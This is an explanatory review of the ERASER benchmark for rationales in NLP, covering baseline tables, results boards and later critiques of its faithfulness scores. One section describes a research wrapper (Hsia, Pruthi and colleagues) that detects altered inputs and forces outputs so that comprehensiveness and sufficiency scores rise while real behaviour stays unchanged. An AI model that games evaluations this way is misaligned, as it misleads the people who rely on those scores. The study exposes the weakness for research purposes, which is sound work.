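Leaving the scores out avoids that mistake, but it also means that ERASER cannot rank a hard-selection model against a soft method on faithfulness.

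## Baseline results, the results board and later use

DeYoung and colleagues report their baselines in two groups. They score hard-selection models, which pick out pieces of text, only on agreement with human rationales, and they score models that rank text by importance on faithfulness as well. The baselines date from 2019 and 2020 and are mostly of historical interest, but their results show how much a score depends on the kind of evidence people marked.

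### Baselines that select text

The joint model follows Lei and colleagues, whose selector and predictor are trained together. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version from labels alone and another with an added loss term that penalises the selector for disagreeing with the human rationales. In both cases they kept the model that predicted labels best on the validation data, without considering the quality of its highlights.

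The pipelines train their sentence selector and label predictor separately. The selector learns from the sentences people marked and a random sample of others. The predictor learns from the human-marked evidence, but at test time it receives what the selector chose. An older pipeline from Lehman and colleagues uses GRUs, which process a text token by token as LSTMs do, and a newer one uses BERT for both stages. On CoS-E and e-SNLI, whose texts are too short to divide into sentences, the BERT pipeline selects tokens instead.

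These are the results for the joint model trained with human rationales and for the BERT pipeline. The label score is accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Joint: label | Joint: IOU F1 | Joint: token F1 | Pipeline: label | Pipeline: IOU F1 | Pipeline: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
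| BoolQ | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.052 | 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.331 | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

The BERT pipeline's IOU F1 is 0.835 on FEVER and 0.052 on BoolQ. This gap overstates the difference in how well it finds evidence, because the pipeline selects only one sentence. In FEVER, a single sentence is usually the whole rationale. In BoolQ, the rationale is a paragraph of about 110 tokens, while an average sentence has about 20. Even a perfectly chosen sentence of that length covers less than a fifth of the paragraph, so it cannot reach the IOU of 0.5 that counts as a match. Its token F1 would be about 0.31, which makes the pipeline's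 actual 0.134 look less poor.

A similar limit applies to the film reviews. The exhaustive validation rationales have about twelve spans per review, and one predicted sentence can match only one of them. The highest possible IOU F1 is therefore about 0.15, and the pipeline scored 0.075.

The joint model trained without human rationales scored zero on both overlap measures on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to degenerate training, but do not explain those on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER. On FEVER the model's label score was 0.718, almost the same as the 0.719 it reached when trained with rationales. Evidence makes up a fifth of an average FEVER document, so even random highlighting would have overlapped with some of it, and the selector must have selected almost nothing. The model's input also included the claim, and the model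 probably predicted the label from the claim's wording. Giving every claim the same label would score only about 0.33, so the wording seems to reveal a good deal about the label.

Label predictions were also weak on the two long-document datasets. On the trial reports in Evidence Inference, the joint model scored 0.461, slightly below the 0.472 that Lehman and colleagues had reached with the prompt alone. Only the BERT pipeline clearly did better. On BoolQ, the joint model scored 0.381, which is what a model would get by giving every question the same answer if that answer were correct for about 62% of them.

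Training on human rationales often improved the joint model's highlights but not its labels. On the film reviews, it raised IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285 and the label score from 0.920 to 0.914.

The joint model predicted labels better than the BERT pipeline on the four datasets where both used BERT. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the pipeline may do worse because it can select only sentences, while the joint model can select any part of the text. But the gap is largest on CoS-E and e-SNLI, where the pipeline selects tokens rather than sentences. Another likely cause is that the pipeline's predictor was trained on human highlights but then had to use machine-selected ones. On e-SNLI, where a highlight averages fewer than two words, one wrong selection may leave the predictor with nothing useful.

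In Salesforce's announcement, DeYoung and colleagues concluded that many models are close to human performance at predicting the outputs on these datasets but "lagging far behind" at explaining them. Their own baselines do not support the first claim on every dataset. The best label score on MultiRC was 0.655, while Khashabi and colleagues measured a human F1 of 0.818. The second claim is hard to judge from overlap scores when a baseline could not have selected evidence of the right length.

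### Importance scores from one classifier

For soft selection, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset on full texts and scored the tokens in three ways, using the classifier's attention weights, its gradients and LIME. The classifier is the same for all three, so any difference comes from the explanation method. The table gives the AUPRC, with random scores for comparison.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
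|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

On CoS-E, random scores agreed with human rationales better than gradients or LIME did, and attention beat the random scores by only 0.012. On FEVER, attention and gradients both scored below random. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees best with human rationales. This holds for five of the datasets, but the margin is large only on Evidence Inference and BoolQ. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the random scores over ten runs and report no spread for the other methods, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

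The ranking by faithfulness is different. Each cell below lists comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better), both averaged over the five rationale lengths.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
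| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME does best on both scores for six of the seven datasets. This is partly to be expected, because LIME finds important words by deleting words and measuring the change in the output, and ERASER's scores work in much the same way.

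On Evidence Inference, attention ranked the evidence that doctors had marked far better than chance, but its comprehensiveness was about zero. This probably reflects the classifier more than attention. The classifier's label score was only 0.429, so it had probably learned little from the reports, and if a classifier largely ignores its input, every explanation of it will have a comprehensiveness near zero. Removing random tokens also had no effect, and no method's comprehensiveness reached 0.05. The result is therefore weak evidence that attention gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, although DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier findings of that kind. They also observe that the methods differ only marginally where the classifier predicts labels badly.

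The e-SNLI result is harder to dismiss, since the classifier's label score of 0.960 shows that it used its input. The score is oddly high, given that the later E-BART model reached an accuracy of 90.1% on the same corpus. When the classifier received only the tokens with the most attention, its confidence fell by 0.583 on average, compared with 0.487 for random tokens. Jain and colleagues pointed out that the network's internal representation of a word also holds information from other words. This could explain the larger drop, since a high weight on one position may reflect words elsewhere in the pair that are removed when only the top tokens are kept.

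### A results board without a ranking

GLUE gave each system a single score and ranked the systems publicly. DeYoung and colleagues promised a leaderboard for ERASER too, but said that it was "better viewed as a 'results board'" because they did not privilege any one metric. Among their baselines on MultiRC, the joint model has the better label score and token F1, but the BERT pipeline has the better IOU F1, so the ranking of the two depends on which metric is used.

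It is unclear how many entries the results board received, when it was last updated and whether the site still runs. Researchers had little reason to submit results because ERASER's test sets were public, so anyone could run the scoring program themselves and publish the scores in a paper.

In *SciFact*, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, systems judge scientific claims and select the sentences that justify each judgement. Its results board did attract entries, with well over a hundred listed by April 2025, dated from January 2021 to January 2025. The board reports one F1 score for selecting evidence sentences and another that also requires the correct label, and it sorts entries by the second.

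| Submission | Date | Evidence sentences, F1 | Sentences and label, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | January 2021 | 0.461 | 0.395 |
| MultiVerS | June 2021 | 0.743 | 0.672 |
| ARSJoint (pre-training) | January 2022 | 0.790 | 0.655 |
| +VeriRel(N5)Top5 | October 2024 | 0.748 | 0.677 |

Scores rose quickly in the first half of 2021 and then barely changed. More than three years after MultiVerS, the top entry scored half a point higher. Counting submissions also overestimates the activity, since many are anonymous, many have names such as "test", and several have exactly the same scores as MultiVerS, presumably because people uploaded its predictions again.

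The SciFact board's sorting has the effect that ERASER's designers wanted to avoid. ARSJoint selected evidence better than any entry above it, but it ranked 22nd because its labels were worse. ERASER's board has no single winner, so readers have to compare several columns and decide for themselves, but teams also have less to compete for. The SciFact evidence scores cannot be compared with the 0.835 on FEVER, because ERASER gives a system the right document, while entries on the SciFact board list search methods as part of the system.

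### One sentence at a time

Researchers who used ERASER's data published their scores in their own papers. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, wanted a model that selects evidence without learning from human rationales and without the random sampling that made the joint model unstable. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and pair each one with the claim or question. Add one more input that contains the claim or question alone.
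2. Run BERT on every input separately. Each run gives a score for every label, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in that input.
3. Turn the confidences into weights that add up to 1, and train on the weighted sum of the prediction errors.
4. At test time, use the label from the input with the highest confidence, and show its sentence as the rationale.

With cᵢ for the confidence in input i and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the weights concentrate, the weights and the training cost are:

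wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

cost = Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ

Suppose that, for the claim that Marrow Lake has never frozen, the sentence about 1963 gives an error of 0.1 and the sentence about the lake's depth gives an error of 0.7. The loss is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the weights of sentences that lead to the right label, even though those sentences aren't marked for the model. The weights must add up to 1, so the model cannot reduce the loss by giving every sentence a low weight.

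The predicted label depends only on one sentence and the query, so the rationale is faithful at the sentence level, though not at the word level. The network scores each sentence without access to the others, so it cannot encode a label in the position of the sentence it picks, which is how a Trojan explanation can work. But it also loses the surrounding context, including whatever a pronoun refers to.

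Glockner and colleagues tested this on FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, because all of a document's sentences must fit in memory at once. They counted whole sentences instead of tokens and compared each prediction with the most similar human rationale, since one complete piece of evidence is enough to justify a label. The last column gives the share of records for which the model predicted the correct label and selected every sentence of one human rationale. The figures are percentages, and those for their own models are averaged over three training runs.

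| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Evidence F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT on the whole document | 90.2 | – | – |
| | ERASER's BERT pipeline | 87.7 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| | One sentence, labels only | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| | One sentence, with human rationales | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |
| MultiRC | BERT on the whole document | 67.3 | – | – |
| | ERASER's BERT pipeline | 63.3 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
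| | One sentence, labels only | 65.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | One sentence, with human rationales | 67.4 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| Movie Reviews | BERT on the whole document | 90.1 | – | – |
| | ERASER's BERT pipeline | 86.0 | 71.7 | 40.7 |
| | One sentence, labels only | 53.3 | 40.4 | 18.4 |
| | One sentence, with human rationales | 85.6 | 72.6 | 43.9 |

The method succeeded most clearly on FEVER. Without any human rationales, it predicted labels as well as BERT did from the whole document. It also reached an IOU F1 of 75.6% on ERASER's original measure, where the joint model without rationales had scored zero. Scores can depend heavily on the choice of measure. On the film reviews, the same predictions from ERASER's pipeline have an evidence F1 of 71.7% and an IOU F1 of 7.5%.

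#### Why the film reviews defeated it

The labels-only model did little better than chance on the film reviews. It correctly classified 93% of the negative validation reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. A review usually contains both praise and criticism, so it is easy to find a sentence that supports the wrong label. In a positive review of *Primary Colors*, the model chose a closing remark that the film is "scary" and answered "negative". Training makes the problem worse because every complimentary sentence in a negative review teaches the network to treat compliments as negative or give them less weight. The problem is smaller in FEVER, where a document normally has evidence for only one side. Human rationales solved most of the problem on the film reviews by showing the model which sentences carry the reviewer's verdict.

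#### What MultiRC labels depend on

On MultiRC the zeros in the last column are inevitable, since every human rationale there has at least two sentences and these models select one. The striking figure is the label score. A model restricted to one sentence matched BERT with the whole passage, on a dataset whose questions are meant to require several sentences. ERASER's copy probably includes questions that one sentence can answer, and Glockner and colleagues provide further evidence of how easy many records are. They sorted the 4,848 test records by how many of three single-sentence models answered correctly:

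- All three models solved 2,314 records, and on these BERT with the whole passage had an F1 of 93.3%.
- None solved 641 records, and on these BERT's F1 was 11.8%.

BERT tended to fail on questions that needed more than one sentence, even though it had the whole passage. A classifier given only two numbers, one sentence's word overlap with the question and with the proposed answer, scored 58.1% on the full test set and 69.7% on the easy records.

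Glockner and colleagues also tested whether models answer "false" merely because they find no support. They removed all the human evidence from the validation passages and ran BERT again. It still recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones, so rejecting an answer evidently takes little evidence. For correctly rejected answers, training the single-sentence model with human rationales raised the share of its chosen sentences that matched the human evidence from 36.2% to 80.3%, but label scores hardly improved. They suspect that supervision can teach a model to display sentences it doesn't need, which makes its rationales less faithful. This is a good reason to be wary of high overlap scores from any model trained on human rationales.

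The labels-only model was also unstable on MultiRC. In one of its three training runs, none of the sentences it selected were in the human-annotated evidence, yet its label F1 was 60.9%.

#### Claims that give away their label

FEVER Symmetric adds new evidence and claims so that the wording of a claim no longer predicts its label. BERT scored 64.5% on its 717 test claims, down from about 90%. The single-sentence models scored 65.1% when trained without human rationales and 67.8% with them. The drop is consistent with ERASER's joint model having labeled FEVER claims from their wording. Because the model always sees the claim along with the selected sentence, choosing the correct sentence does not prove that it used the sentence's content. The advantage of training with rationales is small here and varied by several points between runs.

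### Scoring existing classifiers on the film reviews

Other researchers have continued to use ERASER's film reviews to compare explanation methods, because their span-level annotations suit methods that highlight phrases. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* presents one such method, MaRC, which learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every word, where 0 replaces the word with padding. MaRC searches for the mask that keeps the classifier confident when only the highlighted words remain and unconfident when only the other words remain, and it penalises highlighting too much. Each word's value also affects those of its neighbours, so the highlights tend to form phrases.

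On ERASER's exhaustive test reviews, with a BERT classifier that had learned only from labels, the main results were:

| Method | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agreed best with the human annotators, but token F1 is nearly useless as evidence of this. Annotators marked 31.4% of the words in these test reviews, so a program that highlighted every word would score up to 0.48, better than MaRC. An estimate based on the exhaustively annotated validation reviews, where 19% of the words are marked, was lower, at 0.32. IOU F1 separates the methods more clearly, and MaRC's advantage there is expected of a method built to produce phrases.

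Shapley value sampling adds the words of a text one by one in random order and credits each word with the change in the output. It has the best faithfulness scores by a wide margin, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* calls unsurprising because the procedure closely resembles how the scores are calculated. The same caution applies to LIME's faithfulness scores in ERASER's baselines.

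LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.496 in the later study but 0.187 in ERASER's own table for film reviews. The later study averages over 19 lengths, from 5% to 95% of the words, while ERASER averages over five lengths of at most 50%. The later study also measures changes in the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one, replaces words with padding, and uses a different classifier. Any of these differences could raise or lower the score, so only scores within the same table can be safely compared. MaRC is also slow, and can take two to three minutes to explain one prediction of the BERT classifier.

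### Reuse of the scores and the data

ERASER's metrics have also been used on datasets outside the benchmark. The ferret library reimplemented them with a simpler format and slightly different formulas. Muscato and colleagues and Reichel both used them on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with marked words that is not part of ERASER. Muscato and colleagues compared classifiers with IOU F1 and AUPRC, and Reichel scored a rule-based detector.

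In 2022 the GitHub user SuperMX proposed adding a similar evaluation to a project for rule-based text classification, in *ERASER scripts for hatexplain in /scripts folder*. The change copied ERASER's whole code repository into the project, and a reviewer objected that a script should download it when needed. The remaining work included letting ERASER's code accept data files with names other than "train", "val" and "test". Researchers who wanted only ERASER's formulas also had to adopt its file conventions, which helps explain why libraries such as ferret rewrote the formulas.

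TensorFlow Datasets, a collection of ready-to-load datasets, also offers a converted copy of ERASER's MultiRC that keeps the evidence as plain text without token positions. This is enough to train a sentence selector, but calculating token F1 requires first locating each evidence sentence in the passage.

### Language models that highlight evidence on request

Large language models can mark evidence without training on rationales, but it is hard to compare their performance with that of ERASER's baselines. *Lost in Interpretation* scored the highlights of two prompted models on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These scores measure changes in a model's own probabilities, so they cannot be compared with those of the 2020 BERT classifiers.

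The Allen Institute for AI's SciFact leaderboard has one entry that names a GPT model, dated March 2023. Its F1 for evidence sentences was 0.367, below the 0.461 of the institute's own VeriSci. The entry does not identify the version of GPT. Its title mentions a database, so the low score may be due to the search for documents rather than the model's reading of them. The result is too old to be much evidence about current models.

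A fair comparison on overlap would also need carefully written prompts. The BERT pipeline learned from almost 98,000 FEVER records that evidence in that dataset means whole sentences, while a prompted model would have to get this from its prompt. The same holds for BoolQ's use of paragraphs and e-SNLI's rule against marking the premise of neutral pairs. Explaining these conventions in the prompt could raise a model's score considerably even if the model understood the text no better. The human rationales for the test sets have also been public since ERASER's release, so a language model's training data may include them.

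## Where the faithfulness scores fail, and proposed repairs

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on a classifier's predictions for text with words missing. When a program cuts "the cast is superb" from the 17-token film review, the classifier receives "The opening drags, but and I laughed until the credits rolled." If the classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data probably contained no sentences like this, which makes the input out of distribution. Confidence may fall because the praise is gone or because the sentence is broken, and the score is the same either way.

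### What broken text does to a classifier

Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, had already pointed out that lost information and unfamiliar input can cause the same drop in performance. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument incomplete in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that, for a single trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the drop. A different classifier, trained on text with words removed, might have responded differently.

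Hase and colleagues' own objection is that importance scores can depend on more than what the classifier learned from its data, which is what people expect them to reflect. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to label single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. The placeholder never occurs in the dictionary, so the classifier's response to it comes from the model's starting point, its training settings and its random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Two classifiers that learned the same things from the dictionary could therefore give "superb" different importance. They call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, and apply the same argument to scores such as sufficiency.

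They also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on SNLI and SST-2 with ten random seeds each. They then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways:

- delete the tokens, the usual choice in earlier evaluations, including ERASER's;
- replace them with the placeholder for a hidden word;
- replace their vectors with zeros;
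- leave them in place but make the network's attention ignore them;
- average the predictions over likely substitute words from a language model.

Since the same tokens were removed each time, any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. The placeholder and the attention method lowered accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention method did. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. A comprehensiveness score therefore depends partly on how the words were removed, and ERASER's submission format does not record the removal method.

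### How human highlights score

One might expect human highlights to do well on these scores, since careful readers mark the evidence that settles a label. Carton, Rathore and Tan's *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* tests this on four of ERASER's datasets (Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), on film-review excerpts, and on Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. The team trained four kinds of classifier on full texts, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, and then deleted words according to the human marks. The paper defines sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability, counting negative falls as 0, so higher is better.

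Human rationales did not reliably score well. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate classifier, but on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the simpler logistic regression or random forest. Comparing classifiers by sufficiency can therefore favour the less accurate one. Comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5, than for the simpler models.

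Low scores had several causes. For a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, sufficiency was 0.005 because the annotator's highlight left out the album's title. In a contradictory e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator marked sensible words, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the classifier had not learned that the two words conflict.

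The scores can also be misleadingly good. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no personal attack, so the annotator marked nothing. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text.

#### Correcting for the default answer

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the fall in probability when the classifier receives an empty text. Apart from limits that keep the results between 0 and 1, their definitions reduce to:

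normalised sufficiency = (m(r) − m(∅)) / (m(x) − m(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = (m(x) − m(x∖r)) / (m(x) − m(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty text, and m is the probability the classifier gives, for each input, to the label it predicts from the full text. In the film review, m(x) is 0.90 and m(r) is 0.85, so ERASER's sufficiency is 0.05, which looks good. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty text, normalised sufficiency is 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. If it gives "positive" 0.85 on an empty text, normalised sufficiency is 0, because the rationale gives "positive" the same probability as no text at all.

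The correction made sufficiency much lower for comments without an attack. On FEVER, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. This difference mostly disappeared after the correction, so it probably came from the classifier's bias towards "supported". Similar differences between labels remained on Movie Reviews and MultiRC. The correction is unstable when the classifier is about as confident on an empty text as on the full one, because the divisor is then close to zero and small changes produce large swings in the corrected score.

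RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the faithfulness scores kept changing, in some cases considerably. Comparisons of explanation methods should therefore use the same saved copy of a classifier.

#### Classifiers that learn from highlights

Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the human rationales alone to make it familiar with short snippets. This improved accuracy on snippets in four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. The gain suggests that an ordinary classifier struggles with e-SNLI highlights partly because of their form, not because evidence is missing. But the classifier may also have learned to identify e-SNLI's neutral pairs by their lack of premise highlights.

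On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, meaning that the probability of the predicted answer fell by 0.15 on average when the classifier saw only the rationales. Yet the classifier was more accurate with the rationales alone than with the full passages. ERASER's faithfulness scores don't reflect this gain because they measure only the classifier's confidence, not whether its answers are correct.

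Another test removes random tokens from the rationale, a few more each time, and tracks sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If sufficiency holds up while comprehensiveness falls quickly, the marked words are redundant, as when two sentences each show that a lake has frozen. If sufficiency falls quickly while comprehensiveness holds up, the words work only in combination. Film-review rationales followed the first pattern, and those in e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly followed the second. This fits MultiRC, whose questions require information from several sentences.

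### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

If text with words removed is easy to recognise, a system can treat it differently from real text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to show how much this can inflate faithfulness scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

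Their system wraps an existing classifier and its explanation method. It has two added parts:

1. A detector, itself a BERT classifier, decides what kind of text has arrived. For film reviews there are five possibilities: an original review, only the rationale of a positive or a negative prediction, or a review without the rationale of a positive or a negative prediction.
2. A wrapper sets the output. For an original review, it passes on the classifier's own probabilities. For a rationale alone, it gives the detected label a probability of 1. For a text without its rationale, it gives the detected label a probability of 0.

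In the running example, the classifier still labels the full review positive with a probability of 0.90, and the explanation is still "the cast is superb". But comprehensiveness rises from 0.30 to 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, and ERASER's sufficiency improves from 0.05 to 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, which are the best possible values for that review.

#### Why the scores have a joint limit

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores. The two can then be added, with comprehensiveness first:

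(m(x) − m(x∖r)) + (m(r) − m(x)) = m(r) − m(x∖r)

The probability on the full text cancels out of the sum, leaving the label's probability on the rationale alone minus its probability on the rest of the text. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the classifier is certain of the label from the rationale alone and gives it zero probability on the rest of the text. For the unwrapped film review, the sum is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which equals 0.85 − 0.60. In ERASER's original notation, the same limit applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

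The limit also means that the higher one score's maximum is, the lower the other's. If a classifier's probability on the full text is 0.99, comprehensiveness can reach 0.99 but reversed sufficiency can reach only 0.01. At a probability of 0.60, the maximums are 0.60 and 0.40.

#### What the wrapper achieved

The explanations in this experiment were the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores. Each cell gives the value without the wrapper, then with it. The sign of sufficiency is reversed.

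| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness | Reversed sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Movie Reviews, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradient | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |

The classifier's label F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movie Reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. On MultiRC, the detector sometimes misclassified original texts as altered, and with attention the F1 fell from 71.4 to 70.3.

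Hsia and colleagues report that the wrapper raised average confidence on film-review rationales to 100%. If so, reversed sufficiency could not be negative, yet its value for attention is −0.09. This inconsistency is far too small to explain the gain in comprehensiveness.

The scores describe the wrapped system correctly, since it does lose all confidence when the rationale is removed, but nobody uses the system on texts with the rationale cut out. Two systems with the same answers and explanations on real reviews can have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89, so the score partly reflects behaviour that no user will see. Nobody has shown that researchers cheat like this, and the method needs a detector for every pair of classifier and explanation method. A milder worry is that ordinary design choices may accidentally change how classifiers behave on broken text, and some would score higher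 on a benchmark by luck.

### Comparing a rationale with random words

Basu and Chakraborty take a different approach in ICE and leave the model alone. Their measure is the win rate, which they also compared with overlap with human highlights, and they calculate it in four steps:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores and remove or replace the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the original prediction survives, using the same formula as normalised sufficiency but without limiting it to between 0 and 1.
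3. Repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size.
4. Report the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

A win rate of 50% is chance level, and Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55% as positive evidence. One version of their test deletes the unselected tokens. Another, which they call retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples, after excluding words that would give away a label.

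Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model gives a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so 79% of the gain over the empty text remains (0.22/0.28), and the win rate is 92%. After infill, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61, so 39% of the gain remains, and the win rate is 68%. Infill preserves the length of the text but not its grammar, so the input is still unlike anything in the training data.

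#### How often the verdict changes

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: SST-2, full-length film reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI and news articles sorted by topic. For attention-based explanations, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of the 28 model-dataset pairs.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
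|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The gap between deletion and infill was largest for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, at 44 points. Qwen 2.5 scored 77.3% and 77.5% on the same dataset, so the choice made almost no difference. Deletion usually gave the higher rate on short texts, and infill usually did on IMDB, perhaps because a long review barely resembles a review after four-fifths of it is deleted. Basu and Chakraborty recommend that researchers report both rates and treat the gap as uncertainty.

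Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations, which now included gradient-based explanations, had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which in some examples picked "a" and ignored the adjectives. The count overstates the problem, because nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, close enough that some may be due to chance. GPT-2 with gradients on e-SNLI had a win rate of 29.5%, which is clearly worse than random.

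Replacing removed words with placeholders worked well for BERT but failed for GPT-2. On 100 SST-2 sentences, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with an unknown-word marker. The least harmful way to remove words therefore depends on the kind of model.

#### Is this fair to ERASER?

DeYoung and colleagues printed a row of random scores for every dataset in ERASER, but they did not test whether an explanation beats random tokens on each individual text. An average can hide that a method does very well on some reviews and worse than random on others. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore only partly right that benchmarks like ERASER report raw scores without showing whether an explanation beats random tokens.

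ICE's direct comparison with ERASER is weaker evidence. It covers 120 combinations of models, reasoning tasks and scores, and it removes steps from a written chain of reasoning rather than words from an input. Basu and Chakraborty counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass for ERASER and a win rate above 55% as a pass for ICE. The two results differed in 53 cases, and 49 of these passed only under ERASER. But ERASER has no pass mark, so these counts depend on the 0.5 cut-off that Basu and Chakraborty chose. The individual cases are more useful. One large Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on SST-2 but a win rate of 20%, so removing random steps usually did more damage than removing the steps identified as important.

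Basu and Chakraborty also ran ICE on BERT with 500 examples each from BoolQ and MultiRC, this time with 100 random sets. None of the four explanation methods was significantly better than random on any example, but the test is coarse. An explanation that beats all 100 random sets gets a p-value (the probability of doing that well by luck) of 1/101, or about 0.01. Because there are 500 tests, they apply a correction that accepts a p-value of 0.01 only if at least 50 examples reach it. A result of zero may therefore mean only that fewer than one explanation in ten beat every random set.

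The method multiplies the computation by about 50. In the study, running it on one model and dataset took around 15 minutes on a single graphics card, but Basu and Chakraborty have not tested ways to make it practical for models above 70 billion parameters.

### Training the classifier on text with gaps

Unlike ICE, which works around the unfamiliar input, Hase and colleagues try to make it familiar to the model through what they call counterfactual training. Every training text appears twice with the same label, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They choose the tokens at random because running a real explanation method on every training text would take far too long.

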